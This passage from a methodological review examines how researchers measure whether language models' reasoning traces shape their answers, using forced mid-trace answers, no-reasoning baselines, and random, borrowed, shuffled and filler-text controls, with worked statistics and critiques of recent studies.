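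On open questions, the direct-answer instruction lowered mean accuracy by about 15 points in the five models whose thinking mode could be turned off completely, which is consistent with the visible steps having helped. The opened box lowered accuracy much further, but it did not reliably stop the reasoning either. Some models reasoned after closing the box and then revised their answer, and others put their working inside it. The judge received only the text outside the first box, so its rates for this condition exclude any reasoning inside that box.

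Experimenters can't assume that a forced answer is immediate just because they used a suffix that requests an immediate answer. They have to check the text of the reply, and an easy first check is its length, since a long reply may contain new reasoning. A reply that contains "84 − 15 = 69" may be correct, but it includes a calculation that the model made after the interruption.

### A box that favoured option A

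Reading a letter from the probabilities avoids this problem because the model never writes any working. But Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026) found a weakness in this method in *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*. They forced answers at every tenth of a trace and took the most probable option letter. Accuracy rose towards the end for most of their models, but with Qwen3-8B it fell substantially between 90% of the trace and the complete trace.

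Ballon and colleagues attribute the fall to the formatting command for a boxed answer. The prompt had asked for a single letter, but 27% of Qwen3-8B's traces contained this command, which biased the forced answer towards "A". The probability on tokens other than option letters rose at the same point.

The model was probably about to start the formatting command that puts its answer in a box. Suppose it gives 90% of its probability to the first token of that command, 5% to A and 3% to C. The experimenter records A, although the model might have gone on to put C in the box. The small probabilities on the letters may carry no information about how the model would answer.

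Boppana and colleagues rescale the option probabilities so that they sum to one. Here, that would turn those figures into a clear lead for A and hide the 90% of probability that falls outside the options. Ballon and colleagues instead track this outside share. When it is high, treating the forced answer as missing would be safer than treating it as a weak preference.

### Answers that need several tokens

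Ballon and colleagues remark that their approach extends easily to longer answers, given a suitable way to combine the token probabilities. The basic calculation is indeed simple. If an answer a consists of the tokens a₁, a₂ and so on, its probability is the product

p_t(a) = Π_k p(a_k | x, r_t, s, a₁, …, a_{k−1})

But this is the probability of one exact wording. "69", "69 pens" and "She has 69 left" mean the same thing, so the probability of that answer is split among them. Longer wordings also tend to have lower products because more numbers below one are multiplied together.

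What the experimenter usually wants is the total for a group m of answers with the same meaning:

P_t(m) = Σ_{a in m} p_t(a)

An answer has far too many possible wordings to add up the probability of each, so in practice the experimenter forces an answer many times from the same prefix, groups the replies by meaning, and uses each group's share as the model's credence, or degree of confidence, in that answer. If 14 of 20 replies give the answer 69, the estimated credence is 70%. An estimate from 20 samples is rough, with a standard error of about 11 percentage points when the true share is 50%.

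In mathematics, software can do most of the sorting. Vitenko's grader accepts any answer that is symbolically equal to the reference, though Vitenko first had to rewrite 8 of the 500 reference answers in MATH-500 into a standard form. Answers in ordinary language are harder to sort. Suppose the question is why a town closed a bridge, and the replies include "ice on the road", "the surface had frozen" and "bad weather". One common test groups two replies if each implies the other. It groups the first two but leaves out "bad weather", because ice implies bad weather but bad weather doesn't imply ice. A looser test would group all three and give a higher credence from the same samples.

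Sampling settings also change the result. Temperature controls how strongly the software favours likely tokens, and at 1 it samples from the model's own probabilities. Ehab and colleagues sampled GPT-OSS-20B at 1 but their other two models at 0.6. At 0.6, two tokens with probabilities of 70% and 30% are sampled about 80% and 20% of the time. Shares from samples at 0.6 are therefore more lopsided than the model's own distribution, and they are not comparable across models with different settings.

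Taking the most probable token at each step avoids sampling but can select a less probable group of answers. If "bad weather" has a 40% chance as a single wording, and a dozen phrasings about ice share the other 60%, the forced answer may well be "bad weather".

Even a well-measured credence is weaker evidence of a held answer when the answer is long. If the answer is an option letter, the whole distribution comes from one position, before the model has written any of its answer. In a sentence-length answer, the model has to continue from the first words it chooses. An opening such as "Because the road" narrows what can follow, even if the model's state at the cut favoured no complete answer. A group's 70% share could reflect a preference that existed before the suffix, or early word choices that happen to lead to the same answer 70% of the time.

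Longer replies also undermine one check on whether a forced answer reports an answer the model already held. If it does, the forced-answer distribution p_t should match the continuation distribution q_t. But a model that reasons at length in its answer section is effectively continuing its reasoning, so the two distributions will tend to match whether or not it held an answer when the trace was cut off. The DeepSeek-R1 distillation came within about two points of its full-trace accuracy on AIME by reasoning in its answer section.

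The held-answer interpretation is better supported when replies are short and their first word distinguishes the candidate answers, as when the answer is a person's name. If the candidate names start with different tokens, the experimenter can read the credences from the first position, much as with option letters.

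## Comparing forced answers with answers given without reasoning

Even a one-token forced answer may be the answer the model would have given without a reasoning trace. The simplest check is to ask the model for an answer before it reasons and compare it with the forced answer. This no-reasoning baseline requires one extra answer per question, but experimenters build it in different ways, and these versions do not always give the same result.

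### Ways to turn reasoning off

The most direct way to get an answer without reasoning is to force one from an empty prefix. The experimenter opens the reasoning section, closes it immediately and adds the same forcing suffix as in the middle of a trace. Datta and colleagues start every series of forced answers this way. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, also write an empty reasoning section into the model's reply, followed by an opening answer tag. *The Zero-Step Thinking* (2025) gives a variant template that fills the section with a dummy thought, "Okay, I think I have finished thinking." This sentence contains nothing about the question, but it can still affect the model's answer.

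Many models also have a no-thinking mode. In Qwen3, this mode inserts an empty reasoning section and then lets the model reply freely, so the model can still reason in its reply. Lei and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B four-option questions with thinking off and found explicit inference in 4% of its replies to humanities questions and 60% of its replies to STEM questions. No-thinking mode is therefore close to a true no-reasoning baseline for the humanities questions, but it often produces a short reasoned answer to the STEM questions.

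Commercial models make this comparison harder because some can reduce their thinking but not switch it off. The amount of thinking also varies between models. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) compared five frontier models with thinking on and off, and their average reasoning per call ranged from 33 tokens for Claude to 2,639 for Qwen3.5. If a model reasons for only 33 tokens, agreement between its answers with and without thinking is poor evidence about how a long trace would affect its answer.

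The experimenter can also instruct the model to answer directly, but models often don't follow this instruction on open questions. The instruction also changes the prompt, so the baseline differs from a mid-trace forced answer in both its prompt and its lack of a reasoning trace.

Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Entertain, then Cancel*, compared full reasoning with two baselines to study how models interpret words such as "some". A listener who hears "Some boys play" usually concludes that not all of them do, although the sentence is still strictly true if they all play. With full reasoning, Qwen3-8B chose the "not all" reading 28.2 percentage points less often than with reasoning turned off by the model's own switch, and 39.7 points less often than with a forced empty reasoning section. If the reasoned answers were the same in both comparisons, the two baselines differed by 11.5 points.

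That is odd, because Qwen3's switch for turning reasoning off also inserts an empty reasoning section. The difference may be noise, since the 95% interval around the 28.2-point effect runs from 16.7 to 41.0, and for the word "or" the two baselines differ by only 3 points, in the opposite direction. Either way, an experimenter who finds a small gap between forced answers and a baseline should first check how much two versions of the baseline differ.

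The best baseline for a forced answer from the middle of a trace is an empty reasoning section followed by the same suffix, because the two prompts then differ only in the reasoning before the suffix. Comparing a boxed forced answer with a freely written baseline would mix the effect of the trace with the effect of the answer format, which can be large.

The reasoned answers need checking as well. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) describes an open-weight model that, when asked how to get to a car wash, tended to wrongly recommend walking, which would leave the car behind. At first, with a limit of 1,024 tokens, the model settled on a wrong answer in 45% to 95% of its thinking runs, depending on the condition, and thinking appeared to help. But 31 of the 35 thinking runs with no committed answer had run out of tokens while still thinking. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, every run finished,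 wrong answers rose to between 85% and 100% of thinking runs, and the apparent benefit disappeared.

### What agreement with the baseline can show

If forced answers from the middle of a trace match the final answer no more often than baseline answers do, the match rate gives no evidence that the model used the trace. A model that answers 69 to the pens question with an empty trace will probably also answer 69 after "Seven boxes of 12 pens make 84 pens", even if it ignores that sentence.

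The baseline's main weakness is still that a model that held the answer 69 from the start would give the same answers as one that solves the question again each time. Testing more questions or cutting the reasoning at more points will not distinguish between them.

A forced answer can also depend on the prefix without being any closer to the final answer. When Kou and colleagues stopped Qwen3-8B after 128 tokens of reasoning, it chose the "not all" reading 37.2 points more often than with thinking off, whereas full reasoning made that reading less common. On average, the early forced answers were further from the final ones than the answers given with thinking off. These runs ended with a stop phrase that mentions limited time, which could have contributed to the difference, but at 1,024 tokens a bare closing tag gave nearly the same result.

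Kou and colleagues call their series of forced readings "an intervention on the trace, not a readout of a hidden interpretation". The same caution applies to forced answers in general. Averages of forced answers also don't show which questions had changed answers, so it is better to compare answers question by question.

### An example with 100 questions

Suppose an experimenter collects three answers to each of 100 questions: the baseline, a forced answer halfway through the trace, and the final answer. The forced answer matches the final one on 70 questions and the baseline matches it on 60. The invented results break down like this:

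| | Forced answer matches final answer | Forced answer matches only the baseline | Forced answer matches neither | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline matches final answer | 58 | not possible | 2 | 60 |
| Baseline differs from final answer | 12 | 20 | 8 | 40 |
| All questions | 70 | 20 | 10 | 100 |

The answer forced halfway through matches the final answer on 70% of the questions, ten questions more than the baseline. It matches on 12 that the baseline missed and misses 2 that the baseline matched. Someone who saw only the 70% figure might report that the model had already reached its final answer by halfway on all of those questions.

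The 58 questions on which all three answers agree account for most of the headline figure, but they cannot show where the forced answer came from. If the baseline and final answers are both 69, the forced answer would also be 69 whether the model held that answer, solved the question again or inferred 69 from the prefix.

The explanations can predict different forced answers on the 40 questions where the baseline differs from the final answer. Suppose the baseline is 84 and the final answer is 69. A model that solves the question again should answer 84. The forced answer matched the baseline on 20 of the 40 questions, but those matches also fit a model that held the baseline answer from the start and had not yet moved away from it.

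On 12 of the 40, the forced answer is already 69. Repeating the no-reasoning computation would have given 84, so the prefix probably contributed. It may have changed the answer the model held, or given the model enough to infer 69 when interrupted. On the remaining 8, the forced answer is some other value, perhaps an intermediate one from the trace. These cases suggest that the prefix had an effect but had not yet led the model to the final answer.

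So the informative match rate is 12 out of 40, or 30%. With a₀ for the baseline, a_t for the forced answer and a for the final answer, the headline rate splits into two parts:

P(a_t = a) = P(a₀ = a) · P(a_t = a | a₀ = a) + P(a₀ ≠ a) · P(a_t = a | a₀ ≠ a)

Here the overall agreement rate is 0.60 × 0.967 + 0.40 × 0.30 = 0.70. With easier questions, the baseline might match the final answer on 90 out of 100. If both conditional rates stayed the same, the overall rate would rise to 0.90, but the forced answers would be no better as evidence of what the prefix contributed.

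Whether 12 matches out of 40 is strong evidence depends on the answer format. If the answers are numbers, chance matches are rare. If there are four options, random letters would match the final answer on about 10 of the 40, so 12 matches would be very weak evidence. The sample is also small, so the 95% interval around the 30% match rate runs from about 18% to 45%.

Sampling can also create false matches. If the experimenter samples the baseline answers, the 40 questions will include some where the model usually gives the final answer without reasoning but happened not to that time. Running the baseline again shows how many matches to expect without the prefix. If the second run matches the final answer on 5 of the 40, only about 7 of the 12 matches can be attributed to the prefix.

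The experimenter also can't apply the 30% to the other 60 questions, because those are probably easier and the model may arrive at its answers to them in a different way.

### Whether models decide early

Datta and colleagues recorded series of forced answers for four Qwen3 models, from 4 to 30 billion parameters, and for GPT-OSS-20B. They used four tasks:

- multiple-choice questions with four options
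- mathematics problems with a single-token answer
- writing a search query for a question about a set of documents
- choosing one software tool from a list

In the search task, they compared queries by meaning, using another model to turn each query into a vector. Two queries counted as the same answer if their vectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9.

Forced answers often changed for a step or two and then changed back. The smallest model, Qwen3-4B, had two or three such flips per trace on the multiple-choice and numerical questions. Datta and colleagues therefore also report smoothed series, in which a new answer counts only after it has lasted several steps.

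| Task | Queries | Answer never changes, Qwen3-4B | Same, after smoothing | Range across Qwen3 models, unsmoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 1,000 | 58.6% | 67.0% | 50.5–67.9% |
| Numerical answer | 500 | 19.4% | 23.5% | 18.2–31.2% |
| Search query | 1,000 | 53.5% | 63.0% | 53.5–68.5% |
| Tool selection | 1,000 | 97.7% | 98.8% | 96.4–99.0% |

The paper's headline figure is that answers changed in 32% of queries, which the smoothed figures roughly reproduce if every query counts equally. Without smoothing, the share is 37%, or 43% if every task counts equally. Some smoothing is reasonable, since a single odd sample isn't a change of decision. But one would also expect frequent flips from a model that has no settled answer and produces a new one at each request, and smoothing removes evidence of this.

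The other headline figure, an average of 760 tokens after the last change, seems to cover only queries whose forced answer changed during the trace. By the paper's formula, a query whose answer never changes should count its whole trace. The tool-selection results don't fit this, because 98.8% of those answers never changed after smoothing, yet only 57% of the reasoning tokens came after the last change. The tool-selection average would then rest on about 12 of 1,000 queries. Since 760 is close to the plain average of the four tasks, those 12 appear to account for about a quarter of its weight. Including the unchanged queries would probably have raised the figure, so leaving them out doesn't favour the paper's argument.

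If a model's forced answer never changes, it matches the answer given without reasoning wherever the trace is cut. The model could then be solving the question again each time as easily as reporting the early decision that Datta and colleagues infer. For Qwen3-4B, at most 41% of the series of forced answers on multiple-choice questions could show an effect of the trace, and barely 2% on tool selection.

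The accuracy results support this reading. Stopping Qwen3-4B before its first sentence lowered its accuracy by 14.6 points on the multiple-choice questions and 60.3 points on the numerical ones. The model could answer most multiple-choice questions about as well without reasoning, so it had little left to decide during the trace. On the numerical questions, most of its early answers differed from its final ones, as in *The Last Word Often Wins*.

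The numerical questions are better evidence that the trace contributes to the forced answer. On these questions, the forced answer usually changes at least once and then stays the same for about half of the trace. A lasting change is hard to explain if the model is solving the problem again from the question alone. The model may have settled on a new answer at that point, or it may have inferred the same answer from the prefix at every later request. Only the first would be a decision, and we can't tell which happened from the length of the remaining trace.

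*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) tested whether forced answers depend on the prefix, using GPT-OSS-20B's traces for the 2025 AIME. The experimenters cut each trace where the prefix was already enough to reproduce the full trace's answer, then corrupted numbers in that prefix. The model kept its answer in 61% of runs with 20% of the numbers corrupted, and in 27% with 50% corrupted. If the model had ignored the prefix, this should have had little effect. Corrupting 20% of the numbers after the cut left the answer unchanged in 95% of runs, but the model could still read the intact prefix, so this result is consistent with either holding an answer or inferring one from the prefix.

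### Answers that stay the same on hard questions

Datta and colleagues report the same pattern on harder benchmarks. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions, the forced answer never changed throughout the trace on 39% of questions. But accuracy was only 5.2%, so at least 87% of these unchanged answers were wrong, even if they included every correct answer. An early answer may go unchanged because the model's reasoning is too weak to correct it.

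On the 2026 AIME, the answer never changed on 27.2% of the problems, and accuracy was 72.7%. Both figures are close to multiples of 1/11, so the test probably covered only 11 or 22 problems. They also add up to almost exactly 100%, as they would if the unchanged answers were the wrong ones. Datta and colleagues do not report the overlap, so this may be a coincidence. If the unchanged answers were wrong, that would fit the finding by He and colleagues that a larger Qwen3 model solved no AIME problems once they had removed the content of its trace. A test this small is weak evidence that early decisions extend to hard mathematics.

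### Rules that treat a correct early answer as a commitment

*Drop the Act* (2026) uses forced answers to make training labels. It places the model's commitment point at the first prefix that yields a correct forced answer, and labels every later step performative because the correct answer was "already extractable". But an extractable answer is not necessarily one the model held. On a four-option question, a random letter is right a quarter of the time, so one lucky early answer would cause all the reasoning after it to be labeled performative. The rule also doesn't require later forced answers to stay correct.

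*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) separates two questions that this rule merges: whether the model can give the correct answer at a certain point, and whether the answer remains correct at every later cut. The experimenters also discard replies that continue the calculation instead of answering immediately. This is a clear improvement and filters out most lucky guesses. But a model that can solve the question in one pass will meet both conditions from the empty trace onwards. Stability across cuts then reflects how easy the question is for the model, and the paper sensibly calls it "observed commitment".

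### Forecasts made before reasoning

Answers to forecasting questions may not depend on the trace, because the model has little to calculate. Sarfati and colleagues gave Eternis-Forecaster 32B, a model trained to predict real events, open-ended questions with short answers, such as the name of a court. They sampled ten answers with full reasoning and ten with an empty reasoning section. The answer given without reasoning matched the model's most common reasoned answer on 67% of the test questions, 64% of a further set from late 2025 and 56% of another from early 2026.

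Sarfati and colleagues conclude that the model has mostly made its forecast before it reasons. Across the test questions, the confidence the model stated with and without reasoning had a rank correlation of 0.90, which is consistent with this conclusion. But the forecasts could also match because the model weighs the same evidence again in the trace and reaches the same candidate, rather than committing to the most likely one as soon as it has read the prompt. The 67% would also be easier to interpret alongside a measure of how often two separate batches of reasoned answers agree. If they agreed 75% of the time, the trace would be changing very little, whereas 95% agreement would mean that reasoning matters on many more questions.

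Their own measurements are evidence against the model being firmly committed to an answer before it reasons on many questions. The immediate answers were often spread over several candidates, and reasoning then concentrated the probability on the leading candidate in about two-thirds of cases. A model whose immediate answers are spread out has at most a leaning before it reasons, and its final choice still depends partly on the reasoning trace.

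Reasoning raised accuracy on the test questions by only 1.9 points, but it changed the model's answers more often than that gain suggests. When the immediate answer was wrong, the model gave the correct answer after reasoning in 4% of cases and the same wrong answer in 72%. In the remaining cases, about 24%, it gave a different wrong answer, and measuring accuracy alone would miss those changes.

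This comparison covers only the start and end of the reasoning. In the 100-question example, it would give the 60 and the 40 but not the split within the 40, which requires forced answers from the middle of the trace. It does show which questions would make those answers informative, about a third of the test questions and 44% of those from early 2026.

### Refusals with and without thinking

In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) made a similar comparison for requests that a model can either refuse or fulfil. They tested four open-weight reasoning models on 2,500 harmful prompts and 2,885 harmless ones that resemble harmful requests. Each model answered every prompt 32 times with thinking and 32 times without. Four classifier models judged whether each reply was a refusal, and the majority of the 32 replies in each mode determined the prompt's label for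 that mode. Between 70% and 97% of prompts kept the same label when thinking was on, depending on the model and the set of prompts.

With only two labels, much of this agreement could arise by chance. Qwen3-8B refused 6% of the harmless prompts with thinking on. If it also refused 6% without thinking, and the two sets of labels were unrelated, they would still agree on 0.94² + 0.06², or about 89%, of the prompts. Phi-4-Reasoning refused 38.5% of the same prompts, so the same calculation would give about 53%. An observed agreement of 90% would therefore be strong evidence of a link between the two answers for Phi-4-Reasoning, but almost no evidence of one for Qwen3-8B.

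Ri and colleagues interpret the thinking largely as rationalisation after the fact, though they accept that some prompts are clear enough for a model to decide correctly straight away. The unchanged labels alone fit both a model that holds its decision from the start and one that judges the prompt afresh in each condition. Ri and colleagues also probe the model's internal state before it reasons, which tests the held-answer account more directly.

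The labels that did change suggest that thinking has a real effect. It made three of the models more likely to comply with both harmful and harmless requests, and made GPT-OSS-20B more likely to refuse both. Random variation would probably not shift a model in the same direction on both sets of prompts. The majority labels also miss smaller shifts. If a model refuses a prompt in all 32 runs without thinking and in 17 of 32 with it, the label stays the same, even though thinking nearly halved the refusal rate.

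## Replacing the trace with random, borrowed or shuffled text

Suppose a model answers 84 to the pens question with an empty trace and 69 after a real prefix. The prefix changed the answer, but something other than its reasoning about the pens may be responsible. It also adds tokens between the question and the answer, and the model does some computation at each one. Its style of worked reasoning might make a careful answer more likely. It contains words such as "boxes" and "84" that could help even if the model followed none of the steps. Any of these might help the model solve the question again, so a better answer than the no-reasoning baseline does not rule out re-solving.

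Experimenters can check this by replacing the prefix with text that keeps only some of these features. A forced answer given after such a replacement is a trace-ablated control.

### Three replacements of the same length

Ballon and colleagues ran controls of this kind on Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters and on GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B. They used the 198 questions of GPQA-Diamond and the 12,032 of MMLU-Pro, which has up to ten options per question. They had each model write a trace for every question in three separate runs, then forced a one-token answer at 10% intervals through each trace.

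At each cut, they also tried three replacements with the same number of tokens as the real prefix:

- **Random control:** tokens drawn at random from the model's vocabulary. Only the length stays the same.
- **Swap control:** the opening of the model's trace for a different question. This keeps the length and the reasoning style, but the content is about something else.
- **Shuffle control:** the prefix's own tokens in random order. This keeps the length and the vocabulary but destroys the sentences.

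For the pens question, the swap control might be "The train leaves at nine and takes four hours", and the shuffle control might be "pens 12 make of 84 boxes Seven pens".

The table gives the results for complete traces. The last four columns show the change in accuracy from the no-reasoning baseline, in percentage points.

| Benchmark and model | No-reasoning baseline | Real trace | Random | Swap | Shuffle |
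|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond, Qwen3-4B | 30.8% | +23.6 | +4.2 | +3.0 | +9.3 |
| GPQA-Diamond, Qwen3-8B | 30.8% | +18.2 | +3.7 | +1.9 | +5.1 |
| GPQA-Diamond, Qwen3-14B | 38.4% | +24.1 | +0.5 | −0.2 | +6.7 |
| GPQA-Diamond, GPT-OSS-20B | 40.6% | +25.1 | −0.2 | −5.7 | +4.2 |
| GPQA-Diamond, GPT-OSS-120B | 42.3% | +30.8 | −3.9 | −3.0 | +0.3 |
| MMLU-Pro, Qwen3-4B | 40.4% | +29.2 | −0.3 | −6.2 | +6.7 |
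| MMLU-Pro, Qwen3-8B | 43.1% | +18.1 | +0.7 | −7.2 | +4.7 |
| MMLU-Pro, Qwen3-14B | 50.4% | +26.2 | −0.8 | −14.1 | +6.2 |
| MMLU-Pro, GPT-OSS-20B | 42.5% | +32.1 | −1.0 | −18.4 | +10.5 |
| MMLU-Pro, GPT-OSS-120B | 46.4% | +33.1 | −1.6 | −13.3 | +10.8 |

Real traces raised accuracy by 18.1 to 33.1 points. Qwen3-8B had the two smallest gains, and its bias towards option A hurt its results on complete traces.

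Random tokens changed accuracy by between −3.9 and +4.2 points. This counts against the idea that a longer context helps a model re-solve the question by giving it more positions to compute at. The swap control, which used reasoning about another question, changed accuracy by between −18.4 and +3.0 points, so the style of reasoning alone doesn't help much either.

Shuffled traces did better, with gains of 0.3 to 10.8 points. Relevant vocabulary therefore explains at most about two-fifths of any model's gain, and usually less. Even that share may overstate how much the words help a model solve the question again. A complete trace usually contains its answer, often more than once, and shuffling doesn't remove it, so a model can use the trace by picking out the answer instead of re-solving the question.

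Together, the controls make re-solving from the question a poor explanation for the gain over the baseline. They provide much less evidence about questions that a model gets right without a trace. On MMLU-Pro, GPT-OSS-120B answered 46.4% of questions correctly at the baseline, and real traces turned a right answer into a wrong one on 4% to 5% of questions. So it was right both with and without its trace on about 42% of questions, more than half of those it finally got right. It could have solved these questions again at every cut.

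### Borrowed traces can mislead

Ballon and colleagues conclude that a trace from another question hurts accuracy. It did so for all five models on MMLU-Pro, but none of the five changes on GPQA-Diamond was statistically significant. The number of options may account for part of the difference, because a model misled into picking an arbitrary letter will still be right a quarter of the time on GPQA-Diamond but only about a tenth of the time on MMLU-Pro.

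When accuracy falls below the no-trace baseline, the replacement text has interfered with the model's ability to answer from the question. GPT-OSS-20B got 42.5% of MMLU-Pro right with no trace but only 24.1% with a trace borrowed from another question. The model may have started to answer that other question, or picked a letter that the borrowed trace supported. Incorrect traces about the same question can also mislead models, as Ballon and colleagues found when they passed traces between models.

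GPT-OSS-20B scored 50.5 points higher with its own traces than with borrowed ones, but part of that gap exists because the borrowed text lowered its score. The 32.1-point gain over the baseline is therefore a better estimate of how much the trace's content contributes.

Random and shuffled tokens are also unlike the text a model normally reads. They might give the model useful room for computation but also confuse it, leaving accuracy roughly unchanged. The two effects are unlikely to have cancelled out in all ten comparisons, but a model may still be able to compute more at positions filled with ordinary prose than at those filled with random tokens.

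### Accuracy and the model's own answer

For the controls, Ballon and colleagues report how often the forced answer was correct, not how often it matched the model's own final answer. These measures differ when the final answer is wrong. If a trace leads a model to the wrong answer of 72 on the pens question, and the forced answer halfway through is also 72, the trace probably influenced that forced answer, but it counts as incorrect. On GPQA-Diamond, real traces also turned right answers into wrong ones on 7% to 11% of questions, so they affected more answers than the gains in accuracy suggest.

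In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) trained Llama, Gemma and Qwen models on grade-school mathematics problems and collected 128 traces with their answers. They then replaced each trace with five others of similar length and measured how far the probability of the model's original answer fell. It typically fell by 0.8 to 0.9 in the Qwen models, and the smallest fall was 0.05, in one of the Gemma models.

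From these falls, Sullivan and Koller conclude that none of their models was using the trace merely as room for hidden computation. This conclusion is too strong for the Gemma model, where another problem's trace left the answer's probability almost unchanged. The large falls are also ambiguous, because the sample traces they print generally end by working out a number, so a borrowed trace gives the model a wrong number to copy. That would make the original answer less likely even if the model could have reached it without any trace. Measuring the same probability after random text would help separate the effect of losing useful content from the effect of a competing answer.

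### What complete traces can and cannot test

Ballon and colleagues compare real traces with the controls but report significance tests only for complete traces. Every complete real trace beat every replacement at p < 0.001. The tests treat three runs of the same question as three separate questions, which exaggerates the certainty, but this makes little practical difference because the gaps are 13 to 50 points.

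A more serious limitation is that a model forced to answer after a complete trace may do little more than copy the result from it. Researchers who use forced answers to track a model's "belief" care mainly about earlier cuts, before the trace has stated a result. Accuracy with real traces rose most steeply over the last 40% of their length, which means that much of the advantage the tests confirm appears late in the trace.

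Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains*, measured how much accuracy depends on the trace stating the answer. They took ten traces by GPT-OSS-120B for each of the 30 problems in the 2025 AIME and forced answers with the words "Thus, the answer is". Accuracy was 91.3% with the real trace and 4% with none. When they covered every occurrence of the correct answer in the trace with a block character, accuracy fell to 73.3%. So the model sometimes relied on the stated answer but could usually answer correctly without it.

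That does not mean the model could have answered much earlier. In one of their examples, the problem asks for a sum, and the trace finds the two numbers to be added, 21 and 49, before it writes 70. With every 70 masked, the trace still contains "21+49". Masking the answer therefore tests whether the model can complete the last step, while a prefix from the first third of a trace may leave many more steps.

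### Shuffling words or lines instead of tokens

The results of a shuffle control depend heavily on what the experimenter shuffles. A token can be part of a word or number, so shuffling tokens may break up the values a model needs. Chen and colleagues also shuffled whole words and lines. The results below are for GPT-OSS-120B.

| Text in place of the trace | AIME 2025 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
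| None | 4.0% | 44.4% |
| Random tokens | 12.5% | 36.9% |
| Trace with its tokens shuffled | 3.3% | 44.4% |
| Trace with its words shuffled | 62.2% | 55.6% |
| Trace with its lines shuffled | 90.9% | 71.2% |
| Original trace | 91.3% | 71.2% |

Shuffling the trace's tokens gave no gain over an empty trace on GPQA-Diamond, close to the 0.3 points that Ballon and colleagues found for the same model. When the shuffle kept whole words intact, the model recovered some of the trace's benefit on science questions and most of it on mathematics. Token shuffling therefore underestimates how much a model can get from a trace without following its argument.

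Chen and colleagues found that shuffling the lines of a trace lowered scores on programming problems by 9.6 points for OLMo-3.1-32B, an open-weight model, and by 6.9 for GPT-OSS-120B. These results contradict their conclusion that the order of the lines barely matters. Across all models and subjects, they put the drop at under half a point. The drop is probably larger for programming because the model has to put the lines of a program back in order, whereas it can copy a three-digit number from anywhere in a shuffled trace.

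Chen and colleagues also replaced each word in the reasoning chain with one drawn at random according to the chain's word frequencies. All three of their models then scored 3.3% or less on AIME, compared with 62% or more when the words were only shuffled. They infer that a model needs the original words but mostly doesn't need their order. However, the size of the drop is hard to explain, because the random text should contain the answer about as often as the shuffled trace does.

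The model's 12.5% on AIME with random tokens is odd, since it got only 4% with no trace. Replies could run to 5,000 tokens, so the model may sometimes have reasoned after the opening words. Reasoning in the reply can raise scores a lot. With its trace removed, DeepSeek-V3.1 solved 46.3% of the AIME problems when it could reply freely and none when the experimenters supplied "Thus, the answer is".

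### Filler text

In 2023, Lanham and colleagues tested a simpler replacement for the trace. They replaced each chain of thought with a row of ellipses, up to the length of the longest chain they had collected for that question. The ellipses never raised accuracy and slightly lowered it on two of the eight tasks, perhaps because the model had rarely seen such text in training. They concluded that models did not use the extra computation alone to do helpful but unstated reasoning.

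Later models sometimes benefit from filler characters. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) reports that inserting characters such as spaces, tabs and full stops raised scores on multiple-choice tests by up to 12.4 points, with gains mostly in smaller models. But adding more than 64 padding tokens badly hurt the performance of every model but one.

Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, tested 13 newer models on synthetic problems without written reasoning. Each prompt included ten solved examples, with the numbers from 1 to 100 as filler both in the examples and before the model's own answer. With the filler, Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 45.8% to 57.0% on nested arithmetic and from 71.8% to 81.8% on four-digit multiplication. Several other models improved on at least one task, but the 235-billion-parameter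 Qwen3 did not improve on either.

The type of filler mattered too. For Qwen3-235B, the fillers that harmed multiplication most when the prompt had no examples helped most when it had five or ten. A newer Qwen model's accuracy on multiplication fell from about 90% to almost zero when the filler was a list of animals, colours or fruits, largely because the model wrote long replies instead of keeping to the short answer format.

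In forced-answer experiments, a random control on one model is therefore weak evidence about another. Length alone did not help the five models that Ballon and colleagues tested, but it may help a newer or larger one, at least on arithmetic. However, Baherwani and colleagues report gains for frontier models using prompts whose worked examples contained filler. Forced-answer experiments usually include no such examples, so the effect there could be much smaller.

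A gain from filler doesn't always mean that the model used the extra positions to solve the question. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) found that filler helped open-weight models only when it came between the question and the answer. This fits the idea that the models work on the question at those positions, since tokens placed before a question can't attend to it. But when Baherwani and colleagues blocked the filler positions from attending to any earlier text, Qwen3-235B still did better on multiplication with filler than without. That benefit can't have come from work on the question at those positions. The researchers suggest that the filler may instead change how the model distributes its attention, or where the answer falls in the text.

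Baherwani and colleagues also cite a 2025 result by Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, that recent models do better without reasoning if the prompt repeats the question. Reasoning traces often begin by restating the problem, so an early prefix might improve the forced answer just by giving the model a second reading of the question. The model would then be re-solving the question with some help from the prefix. The usual controls don't rule this out, because random tokens do not restate the question, a borrowed trace restates a different one, and shuffling scrambles the restatement. An experimenter could test for it by replacing the prefix with repeated copies of the question, matched to the prefix's length.

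### Keeping the trace and removing the question

All these controls keep the question and alter the trace. Chen and colleagues instead kept the trace and removed the question, so that GPT-OSS-120B could not solve the AIME problems again from the prompt.

| Trace | Correct with the question | Correct without the question |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 91.3% | 89.3% |
| Correct answer masked | 73.3% | 63.7% |
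| Correct answer and all letters masked | 68.1% | 18.8% |

With a complete trace, the model hardly needed the question. When the answer in the trace was masked as well, the model was still right 63.7% of the time, so the rest of the trace must usually have contained enough to work out the answer.

Removing the prompt does not remove the question completely, because the trace may restate it. The example trace that Chen and colleagues print opens with a nearly word-for-word copy of the question. This matters little on AIME, where the model solved only 4% of the problems from the question alone. It would matter more on GPQA-Diamond, where the same model got 44.4% right with no trace. The control would also be most informative on GPQA-Diamond, because the model could plausibly re-solve the questions there, but Chen and colleagues report it only for AIME.

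In the last row of the table, the trace has its letters and answer masked, so it is little more than a list of numbers and symbols. The model got 18.8% right from this list alone, 4% from the question alone, and 68.1% from both together. Inference from the trace can therefore depend heavily on the question, as it does in the pens example. If removing the question changes the model's answer, that isn't evidence that the model was ignoring the trace.

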